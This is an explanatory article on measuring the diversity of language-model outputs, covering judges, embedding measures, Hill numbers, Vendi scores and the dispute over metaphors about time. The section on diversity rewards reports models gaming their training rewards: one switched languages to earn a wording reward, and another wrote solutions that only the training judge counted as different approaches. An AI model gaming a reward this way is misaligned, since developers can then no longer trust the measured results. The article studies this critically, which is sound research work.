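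Disagreement between the two orders isn't always a mistake, either. The Thursday proposal adds more to the general one than the general one adds to it, so a judge applying functional equivalence correctly could give a different verdict in each order. The safeguard would then separate the two proposals, as mutual entailment does. For a judge that sorts whole sets, the equivalent check is to shuffle the list, sort it again and see whether the groups change.

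### How well a judge recognises a mathematical approach

Lee and colleagues also checked their judge against people. For each of 20 problems, they chose four pairs of correct solutions, two that they thought shared an approach and two that they thought didn't. Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees labelled the pairs, with two people labelling each pair independently. The two labellers agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80 per cent, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91 per cent in algebra but only 67 per cent in geometry and in counting and probability, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

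The judge agreed with the final labels on 68 pairs, or 85 per cent. This doesn't show that it is better than a person, because the annotators' 80 per cent measures their agreement with each other, not with the final labels. On the 64 pairs where both annotators agreed, the judge disagreed with them only twice. On the 16 disputed pairs, it matched the researchers' decision just six times, which is consistent with guessing given so few pairs. The judge is dependable where people find the answer clear, but its verdicts on disputed pairs carry little information.

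The labels also cover only pairs, so they can't show whether people would sort a whole set into the same number of approaches. As a partial check for bias, the researchers repeated the judging steps with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, and their conclusions held.

A low count of approaches may reflect the problem rather than the model, because many problems allow few distinct approaches. Lee and colleagues kept a problem only if GPT-5.2 could propose at least three distinct approaches that a smaller model could carry out. Fewer than 1 per cent of the problems in a school arithmetic collection passed, compared with 33 per cent of the competition problems used for the main study and 49 per cent of a harder, olympiad-level collection.

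### One approach against two, and two against three

With the judge's groups as labels, Lee and colleagues tested whether cheaper measures could rank sets of solutions by their number of approaches. For each comparison they drew two sets of four correct solutions, one with one more approach than the other, and recorded whether the measure gave the more varied set the higher score. They tested five measures:

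- n-gram distance
- self-BLEU
- the cosine distance between embeddings
- the share of equations that occur only once
- RPD, which compares solutions step by step using embeddings

The measures did well when one set had a single approach and the other had two, but their success rates fell substantially when the sets had two and three approaches, or three and four. This pattern held for solutions from three models and for several embedding models.

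Part of that fall follows from the design. If four solutions all share one approach, none of the six possible pairs differ in approach. If they split two and two, four pairs differ. With three approaches five pairs differ, and with four all six do. The sets in the easy comparison therefore differ by four pairs, but those in each harder comparison differ by only one. A perfect measure that averages over pairs would still rank every set correctly, but a noisy one would do worse on the harder comparisons even if its accuracy on individual pairs stayed the same.

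The pairwise scores are indeed noisy, though. When Lee and colleagues compared single pairs that shared an approach with single pairs that didn't, cosine distance was the weakest of three measures for all three models, and simple n-gram distance was the best for two of them. Small rewrites, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, were enough to push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches. Correct solutions also share much of their text whatever their method, because they restate the same conditions and format the answer in the same way. Where there was a lot of this shared text, n-gram and cosine distances were much worse at telling approaches apart.

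A measure that takes little compute can indicate that all the solutions in a list use one method, but it can't reliably show whether a revised prompt has added a third method to two existing ones. Someone comparing two lists often wants to know the latter.

### Comparing ideas part by part

Yang and colleagues' StructSim uses a language model once per idea instead of once per comparison. The model breaks each idea into core and supporting parts and describes each part's purpose, the mechanism that achieves it, and the implementation (the concrete devices or procedures). Software then embeds these descriptions, clusters similar ones across the whole pool, and compares ideas by the clusters they share. The comparisons need no further requests to a language model, so the same stored descriptions always give the same result.

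The overall similarity of two ideas is a weighted sum:

S = 0.2 · S(purpose) + 0.4 · S(mechanism) + 0.3 · S(implementation) + 0.1 · S(links)

The last term measures whether the ideas connect their purposes, mechanisms and implementations in the same way. Within each level, core items count slightly more than supporting ones. Two ideas for cleaning laundry both use microbubbles, but in one the bubbles stick to dirt and float it away, while in the other ultrasound shakes them so that they scrub it off. Two such ideas would have a similarity of 0.5 if they shared only their purpose and implementation, and at least 0.6 if they shared their purpose and mechanism but had different implementations.

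Twelve engineers compared ideas for four design problems, such as a measuring cup for blind people. In each trial they saw a source idea and two variants, and chose the variant more similar to the source. On the 233 trials where a majority picked one of the two, StructSim matched the majority's choice 87.1 per cent of the time and the best embedding method 56.2 per cent. The difference is about 31 percentage points, which Yang and colleagues report as an improvement of 31 per cent.

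That gap depends heavily on two kinds of trial. In one, both variants kept the core mechanism but only one kept the implementation, and comparing embeddings of the plain text gave the right answer in 1 of 35 trials. In the other, the variants differed only in whether they kept the supporting parts, and the same method was right in 2 of 37. A method that couldn't detect the difference would be right about half the time. The embedding comparison was wrong almost every time, which suggests that the language model that wrote the variants gave the correct ones some misleading feature, such as more extensive rewording. StructSim's lead is much smaller in the other four kinds of trial, where the agreement rates work out at 91 per cent for StructSim and 79 per cent for the best embedding method.

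Someone choosing among the answers may find the separate levels more useful than the weighted total. The story hour and the homework club share a mechanism, an activity for children, but differ in implementation. A board deciding what kind of measure to adopt could count mechanisms, while staff who run the activities could count implementations. Yang and colleagues chose the weights themselves and don't claim they suit every purpose.

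StructSim also needs a fairly large pool. At each level, it sets the clustering threshold so that only the closest 5 per cent of pairs fall below it. Ten library proposals with one mechanism each form 45 pairs, so only two or three would fall below the threshold, although the list contains eleven pairs of paraphrases. Linking each description to several neighbouring clusters, as the software does, would partly make up for this, but the researchers tested it on pools of at least a hundred ideas.

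### When training rewards the measure

Developers can also use a diversity measure as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Adding diversity to the score should counteract such training's tendency to narrow a model's output, if the measure rewards the right thing.

Li and colleagues developed one such method, DARLING, which multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that a classifier labels as different from it. In the library's list, each of the five proposals for later evenings differs from five of the other nine answers, so its score falls to 5/9 of the original, while the proposal to abolish late fines keeps its full score. The classifier was trained on the same annotated pairs as the one in *NOVELTYBENCH*, but it accepts up to 8,192 tokens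 instead of 512.

The researchers also tried a reward for varied wording, measured as the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in none of the other answers. On competition mathematics, the model often earned this reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. After training with this reward, it solved 22.5 per cent of problems at the first attempt, compared with 23.4 per cent after training on correctness alone and 26.9 per cent with DARLING. On everyday prompts, the two diversity rewards led to almost the same variety of wording, but the wording reward produced an average of 3.59 distinct answers in ten, compared with 5.49 for DARLING.

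DARLING's advantage in distinct answers should be treated with some caution because the benchmark and the reward both use measures of sameness trained on the same human judgments. A model that learned to satisfy the classifier would do well on both. One printed example shows how that might look. Asked four times for a single shop that sells leather wallets, the untrained model suggested Amazon every time. After training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach, and Bellroy again with new reasons. Li and colleagues call the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct, but a shopper who only wanted the name of a shop would count three different answers. The gains in mathematics are independent of the classifier because a program checked the solutions.

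Lee and colleagues examined a similar method, DIVER, which rewards differences in wording or in equations between correct solutions. Its textual-diversity score rose during training, and 80.6 per cent of the rise came from greater variation among solutions with the same approach. That figure alone is weaker evidence against DIVER than it may seem. If nine solutions in ten use one approach and the tenth uses another, about 82 per cent of all pairs share an approach, so a general increase in rewording would produce much the same percentage. The fall in the number of approaches is stronger evidence. In sixteen correct solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model, the judge found an average of 2.30 approaches before training and 1.52 after training with the wording reward.

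The next step was to reward the number of approaches directly. During training, a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-35B, grouped the correct solutions by approach, and solutions in small groups earned more reward. Lee and colleagues tried three versions of this reward, then had both the training judge and GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, count the approaches.

| Training | Approaches in 16 solutions, training judge | Approaches in 16 solutions, GPT-5.2 |
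|---|---|---|
| none | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| correctness only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| correctness and judge reward, three versions | 1.66 to 1.79 | 1.43 to 1.50 |

With one version of the reward, the number of approaches fell 18 per cent by the training judge's count and 38 per cent by GPT-5.2's. All three versions left the model with fewer approaches, by GPT-5.2's count, than training on correctness alone did. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the training judge would count as different approaches.

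A less accurate judge could produce some of this gap without any exploitation, because errors pull high and low counts towards the middle. But a linear extrapolation from the two judges' counts in the first two rows predicts that the training judge would count about 1.5 approaches in the last row, fewer than it found with any of the three rewards. The extrapolation is rough, and the experiment covers only one small model. Even so, after developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, that judge's count is poor evidence of how many approaches the model offers.

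## Turning groups and similarities into a number of options

Counting groups gives a common answer the same weight as a rare one. Five pairs of paraphrases contain five answers. The library's list also contains five under the strict criterion, although half of its proposals are for later evenings. But two random picks from the library's list are more likely to give the same answer than two from the five pairs. An effective number reflects this. It is the number of equally common, wholly different items that would be as diverse as the set being measured. This number is 5 for the five pairs and lower for the library's list.

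### Hill numbers

The usual formula comes from ecology, where the items are species. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, give the general form. With pᵢ for the share of group i, the Hill number of order q is

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The order q controls how much weight rare groups get. At order 0 every group counts equally, so the result is the number of groups. At order 1 the formula is undefined because the exponent has a zero denominator, but as q approaches 1 the formula approaches exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of the entropy. At order 2 it becomes 1/Σ pᵢ², where Σ pᵢ² is the probability that two random picks, with repeats allowed, fall into the same group. For the library's strict groups this probability is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.32, so the order 2 result is 1/0.32, or about 3.13.

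| Two outputs count as the same when they share | Sizes | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the exact proposal | 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 3.89 | 3.13 |
| the main proposal | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.97 | 2.38 |
| the kind of measure | 6, 3, 1 | 3 | 2.45 | 2.17 |

The same ten proposals therefore count as anywhere from 2.17 to 5 options. The weight given to rare answers changes across each row, and the definition of a repetition changes down each column. *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025) recommends computing several orders, including infinity, where the Hill number is 1 divided by the largest share, or 2 for the top row.

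Suppose the librarian receives a second list with the same group sizes as the first but no answers in common with it. Together the lists offer twice as many options, and every Hill number doubles. At order 1, for example, it rises from 3.89 to 7.79. Entropy rises only from 1.36 to 2.05, and it would rise by the same 0.69 if each list had a hundred answers. The probability that two random picks differ rises from 0.68 to 0.84, an increase of about a quarter. Because Hill numbers are effective numbers of options, the librarian can use them to say that one list has literally twice the variety of another.

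### Partial credit for similar answers

Hill numbers treat any two groups as completely different, so the Thursday proposal has to be either a separate answer or a repetition. In 2012 Leinster and Cobbold published a measure that accepts degrees. It needs a similarity Z for every pair, from 0 for items with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) explains it through an item's "ordinariness", the average similarity between that item and a random pick from the set. With (Zp)ᵢ for the ordinariness of item i, the measure is

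D_q = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

At order 1 this becomes exp(−Σ pᵢ ln (Zp)ᵢ), and at order 2 it is 1 divided by the average similarity of two random picks.

Suppose the Thursday proposal has a similarity of 0.5 to each proposal for later evenings, paraphrases have a similarity of 1, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. A proposal for later evenings then has an ordinariness of 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the Thursday proposal has 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. The story hour has 0.2, and the two remaining proposals have 0.1 each. The effective number of order 1 is 3.27, which is between the 2.97 we get if we group Thursdays with later evenings and the 3.89 we get if we separate them.

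Accounting for similarity can only lower the result, because it makes items more ordinary. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies both measures to places in AI-generated images but reverses their order, stating that the Hill number is always the smaller.

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, take a different route to the same goal. Their method treats each of n outputs as a separate item and arranges the similarities in an n × n matrix K with 1s on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of K/n then play the part of the group shares. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged, and here the eigenvalues add up to 1. With λᵢ for the eigenvalues, the score is

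VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Pasarkar and Dieng prove that if similarities are 1 within groups and 0 between them, the non-zero eigenvalues are exactly the group shares. In that case, the Vendi score is the Hill number of order 1. They define scores of other orders by putting the eigenvalues into the general Hill formula. For the library's list with the Thursday similarities at 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.53, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.07, and the Vendi score is 3.69.

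The two measures differ most when proposals vary in several respects at once. Suppose a library event is either a reading or a workshop, for either children or adults. Two events have a similarity of 1 if both features match, 0.5 if one matches and 0 if neither does. One list contains each of the four combinations once. Another contains two readings for children and two workshops for adults. Every event in both lists has an ordinariness of 0.5, so Leinster and Cobbold's measure gives 2 for each list. The Vendi score is 2.83 for the first list and 2 for the second. Friedman and Dieng make this point with coloured shapes, and it is a good reason to prefer the Vendi score when ideas combine several features.

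### Ten ideas at a similarity of 0.7

In both measures, a similarity of 0 is supposed to mean that two outputs have nothing in common. But embeddings of outputs in a candidate set rarely have a cosine similarity near 0, because answering the same prompt already makes the outputs somewhat alike. This baseline similarity is called the same-prompt floor. The smart kettlebell and the smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, and a floor about that high matters in a dispute over metaphors about time.

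Suppose a list contains ten ideas that a careful reader would call completely different, and every pair has a similarity of 0.7. Each idea's ordinariness is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73, so Leinster and Cobbold's measure is 1/0.73, or 1.37, at every order.

For the Vendi score, the matrix K/10 has 0.1 on the diagonal and 0.07 everywhere else. One direction represents what all ten ideas share, and its eigenvalue is the sum of each row, 0.1 + 9 × 0.07 = 0.73. The other nine represent contrasts between ideas, and each has an eigenvalue of 0.1 − 0.07 = 0.03. The large eigenvalue contributes 0.73 × ln(1/0.73) = 0.23 to the entropy, and the nine small ones contribute 9 × 0.03 × ln(1/0.03) = 0.95. The total is 1.18, and its exponential is 3.24.

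| List | Correct partition | Vendi score | Leinster–Cobbold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different ideas, all pairs at 0.7 | 10 | 3.24 | 1.37 |
| Ten paraphrases of one idea, all pairs at 0.9 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.10 |

Both measures rank the lists correctly, but a tenfold difference in ideas becomes only a twofold difference in the Vendi score and a 1.25-fold difference in Leinster and Cobbold's measure. The doubling property also fails. When every pair has a similarity of 0.7, twenty different ideas have a Vendi score of 4.21, whereas doubling the score for ten would give 6.49. At the same similarity, Leinster and Cobbold's measure cannot exceed 1/0.7, or 1.43, however long the list. The Vendi score also grows as paraphrases are added, reaching 2.18 for a hundred paraphrases with a pairwise similarity of 0.9.

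A Vendi score of 3.24 means that the list is as diverse, on this scale, as 3.24 items with a similarity of zero to one another. Reading the score as "about three ideas" requires evidence that different ideas have a similarity near zero.

A score can be useful for comparing lists even if it doesn't give an accurate count of the options in each. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out that the absolute score depends on the embedding model and the similarity function, so it compares systems only under the same embedding model. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) computed Vendi scores for the same responses from embeddings and from word frequencies. Models without instruction training scored higher than their instruction-trained versions both ways, although word frequencies gave larger values.

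Virus genomes are an extreme case of this problem. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues, 2025) defines the similarity of two coronavirus genomes as the share of positions at which they match. Nearly all positions match, so the similarities, and therefore the Vendi scores, are close to 1. To compare branches of the viral family tree, the researchers subtract 1 from each score. The emerging Omicron branch had less than half the excess over 1 of the least diverse Delta branch. Such a low excess is a useful warning sign of a new variant, but the score can't sensibly be read as a number of variants.

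The study also shows why the researchers wanted a measure without groups. Hill numbers for the same genomes differed in level and trend depending on which of two standard classifications they used. The Vendi score avoids having to choose a classification but requires choosing a similarity function.

### Rescaling the similarities

If the floor b is known, one remedy is to rescale each similarity s to (s − b)/(1 − b), which turns a similarity of b into 0 and leaves 1 unchanged. Another common method converts distances into similarities with an exponential. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives the general form exp(−uD), where D is a distance and u is a scale that the user sets. The RBF kernel, a popular variant for embeddings, uses exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), where x and y are the two vectors and γ sets the scale.

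Researchers have not settled on a value of γ. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) uses γ = 1 and notes that earlier experiments with the same kernel used γ = 100. The table shows how the choice of γ affects the two invented lists. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2(1 − s), so it is 0.6 between the different ideas and 0.2 between the paraphrases.

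| Similarity used in the Vendi score | Ten different ideas | Ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| cosine, unchanged | 3.24 | 1.65 |
| RBF kernel, γ = 1 | 4.80 | 2.23 |
| RBF kernel, γ = 10 | 10.00 | 9.38 |
| RBF kernel, γ = 100 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| cosine, with 0.7 moved to 0 | 10.00 | 3.56 |
| cosine, with 0.7 moved to 0 and 0.9 moved to 1 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

With γ = 100, ten paraphrases count as ten options. No value of γ gives the correct count for both lists, since any value that separates the ideas also pushes the paraphrases apart. Subtracting the floor corrects the count for the different ideas but makes the count for the paraphrases worse. Only the last row gives the correct count for both lists, and it requires knowing how similar different ideas are and how similar paraphrases are. A librarian can learn these similarities only by labelling pairs, as she would to choose a clustering threshold.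 Even then, the rule fails for the two fruit ideas, as any threshold does.

Stretching the scale can also break the Vendi score, as the closing times show. Suppose calibration gives a similarity of 1 to closing times half an hour apart and 0 to those an hour apart. For 8:00, 8:30 and 9:00, the eigenvalues of K/3 are 0.80, 0.33 and −0.14. A negative number has no real logarithm, so the score is undefined. Friedman and Dieng rule out such cases by requiring a similarity function that never produces negative eigenvalues. Leinster and Cobbold's measure still works and gives 1.33 at order 0, between the one group and the two groups that different grouping rules produce.

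### Entropy and counts without firm groups

Research on detecting wrong answers has produced closely related formulas. Semantic entropy depends only on group sizes. If strict entailment puts each of ten answers in its own group, the entropy is 2.30 whether the answers nearly agree or have nothing in common. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) replaces the groups with a matrix of graded similarities, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and computes the von Neumann entropy, −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ, from its eigenvalues. For the same matrix, this entropy is the logarithm of the Vendi score, so any problem with the scale of the similarities affects both.

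*Generating with Confidence* (2023) offers a count instead of an entropy. In the version that McCabe and colleagues tested, the similarity of two outputs is the average of the two entailment probabilities, one for each direction. The method adds up each output's similarities, including the 1 for its similarity to itself, and puts these totals on the diagonal of a matrix D. As *LM-Polygraph* (2023) writes it out, the normalised graph Laplacian of a similarity matrix S is

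L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix. With λᵢ now standing for the eigenvalues of L, the spectral count is Σ max(0, 1 − λᵢ).

The simpler formula Σ 1/rᵢ, where rᵢ is the total similarity of output i to the whole list, often gives the same count. It does so whenever S has no negative eigenvalues. It is Leinster and Cobbold's measure of order 0. Each output counts for 1 divided by the number of outputs like it, with partial matches counted as fractions.

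In the library's list, the Thursday proposal entails each of the five proposals for later evenings, but they don't entail it, so an ideal classifier gives each of these pairs a similarity of 0.5. The five proposals for later evenings each have a total similarity of 5.5 and together contribute 5/5.5 = 0.91. The Thursday proposal has a total of 3.5 and contributes 1/3.5 = 0.29. The two story-hour proposals contribute 0.5 each, and the remaining two contribute 1 each. The spectral count is 4.19, so the Thursday proposal adds about a fifth of an answer to the four main ones.

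That treats one-way entailment sensibly and doesn't depend on the order of the outputs. With cosine similarities of 0.7, however, the spectral count would be 1.37. The spectral count works better with entailment probabilities because those can be close to 0 for unrelated proposals.

### Answers the model has not yet given

All the numbers so far describe only the answers already on the list. A librarian deciding whether to ask for another ten proposals wants to know how many new answers the model could still give. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed.

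Their simplest tool, the Good–Turing estimate, rests on answers that occur only once. Take any one of n independent outputs and ask whether it was new compared with the other n − 1. It was new if its answer occurs nowhere else in the list. If f₁ answers occur once, this holds for f₁ of the n outputs, so the chance that another output brings a new answer is about f₁/n. The answers already seen make up the remaining 1 − f₁/n of the model's probability, which is the list's estimated coverage. Dividing the number of answers seen, k, by the coverage gives an estimate of the total:

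k / (1 − f₁/n) = kn / (n − f₁)

| Criterion for the library's list | Answers seen | Occurring once | Chance that the next is new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the exact proposal | 5 | 3 | 30% | 7.1 |
| the main proposal | 4 | 2 | 20% | 5.0 |
| the kind of measure | 3 | 1 | 10% | 3.3 |

By the strict criterion, the model may have about two more answers to give. The true number is probably higher, because the division assumes that unseen answers are as common as seen ones, but they are probably rarer. The estimate also assumes that the outputs are independent. If the model wrote all ten proposals in one reply, it may have avoided repeating itself, and the formula would not apply.

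Grouping errors distort the Good–Turing estimate more than they distort the Hill numbers. The classifier error that isolated "Keep the doors open past dinner" leaves four answers that occur once, which raises the estimated total from 7.1 to 10. If every output falls into its own group, the formula divides by zero, so McCabe and colleagues use the spectral count alone. Otherwise, they use the larger of the Good–Turing estimate and the spectral count.

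Missing answers also lower the entropy. The Chao–Shen correction reduces each share in proportion to the coverage, which leaves room for unseen answers. It then divides each term by the probability that an answer with that share would turn up in the list at all, so that rare answers stand in for others like them. With Ĉ for the coverage and p̂ᵢ for the share of group i in the list:

H = −Σ Ĉp̂ᵢ ln(Ĉp̂ᵢ) / (1 − (1 − Ĉp̂ᵢ)^n)

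For the library's strict groups, this raises the entropy from 1.36 to 1.81 and the effective number of order 1 from 3.9 to 6.1.

McCabe and colleagues measured the size of this shortfall. For each of five models and four collections of questions, they compared semantic entropy estimated from ten outputs with a value from a hundred. The plain estimate was too low on average. The table gives the range of mean squared errors, from the best model to the worst, for the plain estimate and for a version of the Chao–Shen correction that uses their combined estimate of the total.

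| Questions | Plain estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (one correct answer) | 0.09–0.68 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (one correct answer) | 0.18–1.43 | 0.12–0.75 |
| POTATO (several correct answers) | 0.35–1.91 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ (biomedical, often several correct answers) | 1.64–2.04 | 0.69–0.83 |

The correction reduced the error in all twenty combinations. On the biomedical questions, the plain estimate's root-mean-square error was 1.3 to 1.4 nats. An error of 1.4 nats changes an effective number by a factor of four. Part of this error is unavoidable, since ten outputs can't have an entropy above 2.30 nats. The reference value can't exceed about 4.6 nats and may also be too low.

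The reverse calculation gives the number of distinct answers that a model with known probabilities should produce. If one draw gives answer c with probability p_c, the chance that c never appears in k draws is (1 − p_c)^k. The expected number of distinct answers is therefore

E[D_k] = Σ (1 − (1 − p_c)^k), summed over all answers c

If a model has exactly five answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, two draws will contain 1.68 different answers on average, ten will contain 3.85 and twenty will contain 4.62. Five different answers in ten draws therefore suggest that the model has more than five.

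d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, use this formula for problems with several correct solutions, where a program checks each solution and identifies which one it is. They warn that the count rises with accuracy. For example, a model that is always right and splits its answers 90 to 10 between two solutions finds 1.57 of them in eight draws. A model that is right only a fifth of the time but splits its correct answers evenly finds 1.14. To separate accuracy from variety, d'Aliberti and colleagues also report the probability that two correct answers differ, which is 0.18 for the first model and 0.50 for the second. One divided by the probability that they match is the Hill number of order 2.

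All seven frontier models tested had fewer than 1.5 effective solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was right every time, but it gave only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average. More draws helped little. On programming problems with several hundred valid results on average, about 500 draws found between one and four. The Good–Turing estimate measures what a model would eventually produce from the same prompt and settings, not how many good answers exist, so it would not reveal the hundreds of missing results. Combining outputs from two models covered more solutions than either model alone.

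### Seventy-three websites

A study's conclusion can depend on which number it uses. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) examined 73 promotional websites that graduate students had made for different real businesses. The course recommended Lovable, a service that builds websites from written instructions, and the grading rewarded original design. An image model, DINOv3, turned a screenshot of each homepage into a vector. One clustering of these vectors put 64 sites into six styles and left nine unassigned.

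| Measure | Effective number of designs |
|---|---|
| Order 0: six styles and nine single sites | 15 |
| Vendi score of order 2, without groups | 12.0 |
| Hill number of order 1 over the groups | 8.0 |
| Hill number of order 2 over the groups | 6.0 |
| Leinster–Cobbold of order 2, without groups | 4.2 |

Boussioux and colleagues report the three middle values. The 15 is a sum, and the 4.2 follows from the average similarity they give for all pairs, 0.228.

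The researchers treat the Vendi score as their main result because it needs no clustering, and the number of styles ranged from three to twelve across 60 clustering settings. The score still depends on what the image model receives. It was 24.2 when they used only the top of each page. It was 2.2 for colour palettes, which they compared using a separate similarity function.

The number of options also depends on the image model. With SigLIP 2, a model trained to match images with text, the average similarity was 0.559. The Vendi score of order 2 is 1 divided by the average squared similarity, including each site's similarity to itself, so it could not have been above 3.1. Boussioux and colleagues do not regard SigLIP 2 as an equivalent check, because it responds to subject matter and all 73 pages promote small organisations. That is a fair reason to prefer DINOv3, but it means the score of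 12.0 applies only to visual style as DINOv3 represents it. Their 95 per cent confidence interval, 9.1 to 15.0, doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of image model.

The paper also compares the designs with the businesses behind them. It describes the businesses as roughly twice as diverse, based on a Hill number of order 2 of 21.6 for 31 kinds of business and a figure of 12.0 for the designs. But the business figure is calculated as if a bakery and a restaurant were wholly different, while the design figure is reduced for partial resemblance. Using the Hill number of order 2 for both gives 21.6 and 6.0, a factor of 3.6, which depends on how finely the businesses and designs are divided. The study shows that many sites had close lookalikes, but without a comparable set of sites made by other means, it can't show that the tool reduced their variety.

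### Tests of the measures themselves

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 measures on three aspects of diversity: how many categories a set contains, how evenly it covers them and how far apart the categories are. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in one aspect at a time, such as sets with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 topics, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets in the right order.

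No measure was reliable on all three aspects of real text. Graph Entropy, which summarises a network built from the embeddings, did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The Vendi score of order 1 reached 0.77. Average pairwise distance, the most common choice in earlier work, was weaker than both on every aspect. One likely reason is that it levels off. With equally common, wholly different topics, the average distance between random picks rises only from 0.90 to 0.98 when the number of topics grows from 10 to 50, so a little noise can hide the change. Some results changed with the embedding model, and with one alternative model, average distance did reasonably well on two of the aspects.

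These results are a reason to avoid ranking large collections by average distance. They are weaker evidence about candidate sets, which may contain ten long outputs instead of 10,000 sentences. The benchmark also tests only whether a measure ranks the sets correctly, so a measure could get a perfect score and still give 3.24 for ten different ideas.

*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses sets of ten outputs, which are closer to what a chooser sees. Its measure links all the outputs by the shortest possible network and adds up a quarter of each link's squared length. An exact duplicate adds nothing, so the measure ignores how often an answer recurs. The paper reports that the measure was competitive with the Vendi score and two other embedding measures at predicting sampling temperature and human ratings of diversity.

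The result is not an effective number, though. Ten different ideas at a cosine similarity of 0.7 would score 1.35, and ten paraphrases at 0.9 would score 0.45. Temperature is a doubtful target, given the earlier hint that it mostly changes wording. The human ratings use a five-point scale, and neither benchmark compares the measure's value with people's counts of the different answers in a list.

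## A disputed case: how many ideas are in the metaphors about time

Two research groups have counted clusters or ideas in language models' metaphors about time and reached very different results. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported two clusters in *Artificial Hivemind* and took them as a sign that different models converge on the same ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, partly with the original group's data.

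### The original claim

Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 for close study. They tested more than 70 models and describe 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.9. One request was for a metaphor involving time.

The researchers computed an embedding of each of the 1,250 metaphors and plotted them along the two directions in which the embeddings varied most. They saw "just two primary clusters" in the plot, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

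Their other results cover all 100 requests. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 responses to a request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. For comparison, random pairs from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar responses to each request and found that they came from about eight models on average. They read this as evidence that the models are hard to tell apart. If the models were completely distinct, all 50 responses would come from one model. If a response carried no trace of its model, the 50 would resemble a random draw. Such a draw would miss any given model with a probability of about 0.125, so it would include about 25 × 0.875 = 21.9 models. Schaeffer and colleagues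 give this second figure and point out that eight is closer to the result for completely distinct models. Nobody has made the same measurement for 25 people with different ideas.

### One common metaphor and many rare ones

Schaeffer and colleagues gathered new metaphors from 15 mostly newer models, with 50 responses per model on each of twelve topics, including time. They labelled 15 of the 750 time responses by hand and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label the rest. Each label records a metaphor's vehicle, the thing it compares time to. A river appears in 80.5 per cent of the responses, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some responses offer several metaphors.

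Jiang and colleagues also shared 2,150 of their responses with the second group. A river appears in 90.2 per cent of these, a thief in 4.5 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent, so weaving isn't the second most common vehicle. These responses come from 43 open-weight models, not the 25 models behind the plot, and weavers may have been more common in the responses from those 25. Still, the labels from both sets show one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, not two main clusters. Jiang and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that dividing the metaphors into rivers and weavers may be too simple. They don't seem to have published a reply.

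The correction makes the metaphors look more repetitive. Of the 1,995 original responses with exactly one vehicle, 92.0 per cent use a river, so two picked at random would both use a river about 85 per cent of the time. If the metaphors were split evenly between rivers and weavers, two random picks would share a vehicle half the time.

### From 1.86 to 37

The 750 new responses about time give very different numbers depending on what is counted.

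| What the number counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Vehicles that occur at least once | 37 |
| Groups of embeddings, by a mixture model | 31 |
| Groups of embeddings, by a network of nearest neighbours | 14 |
| Groups of embeddings, by HDBSCAN | 11 |
| Effective number of vehicles, all responses | 6.23 |
| Effective number, first vehicle in each response | 2.6 |
| Effective number, only responses with one vehicle | 1.86 |

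Schaeffer and colleagues report all of these figures except the 2.6, which is calculated from their published counts. Their effective numbers are Hill numbers of order 1, with the rarest vehicles pooled into one category.

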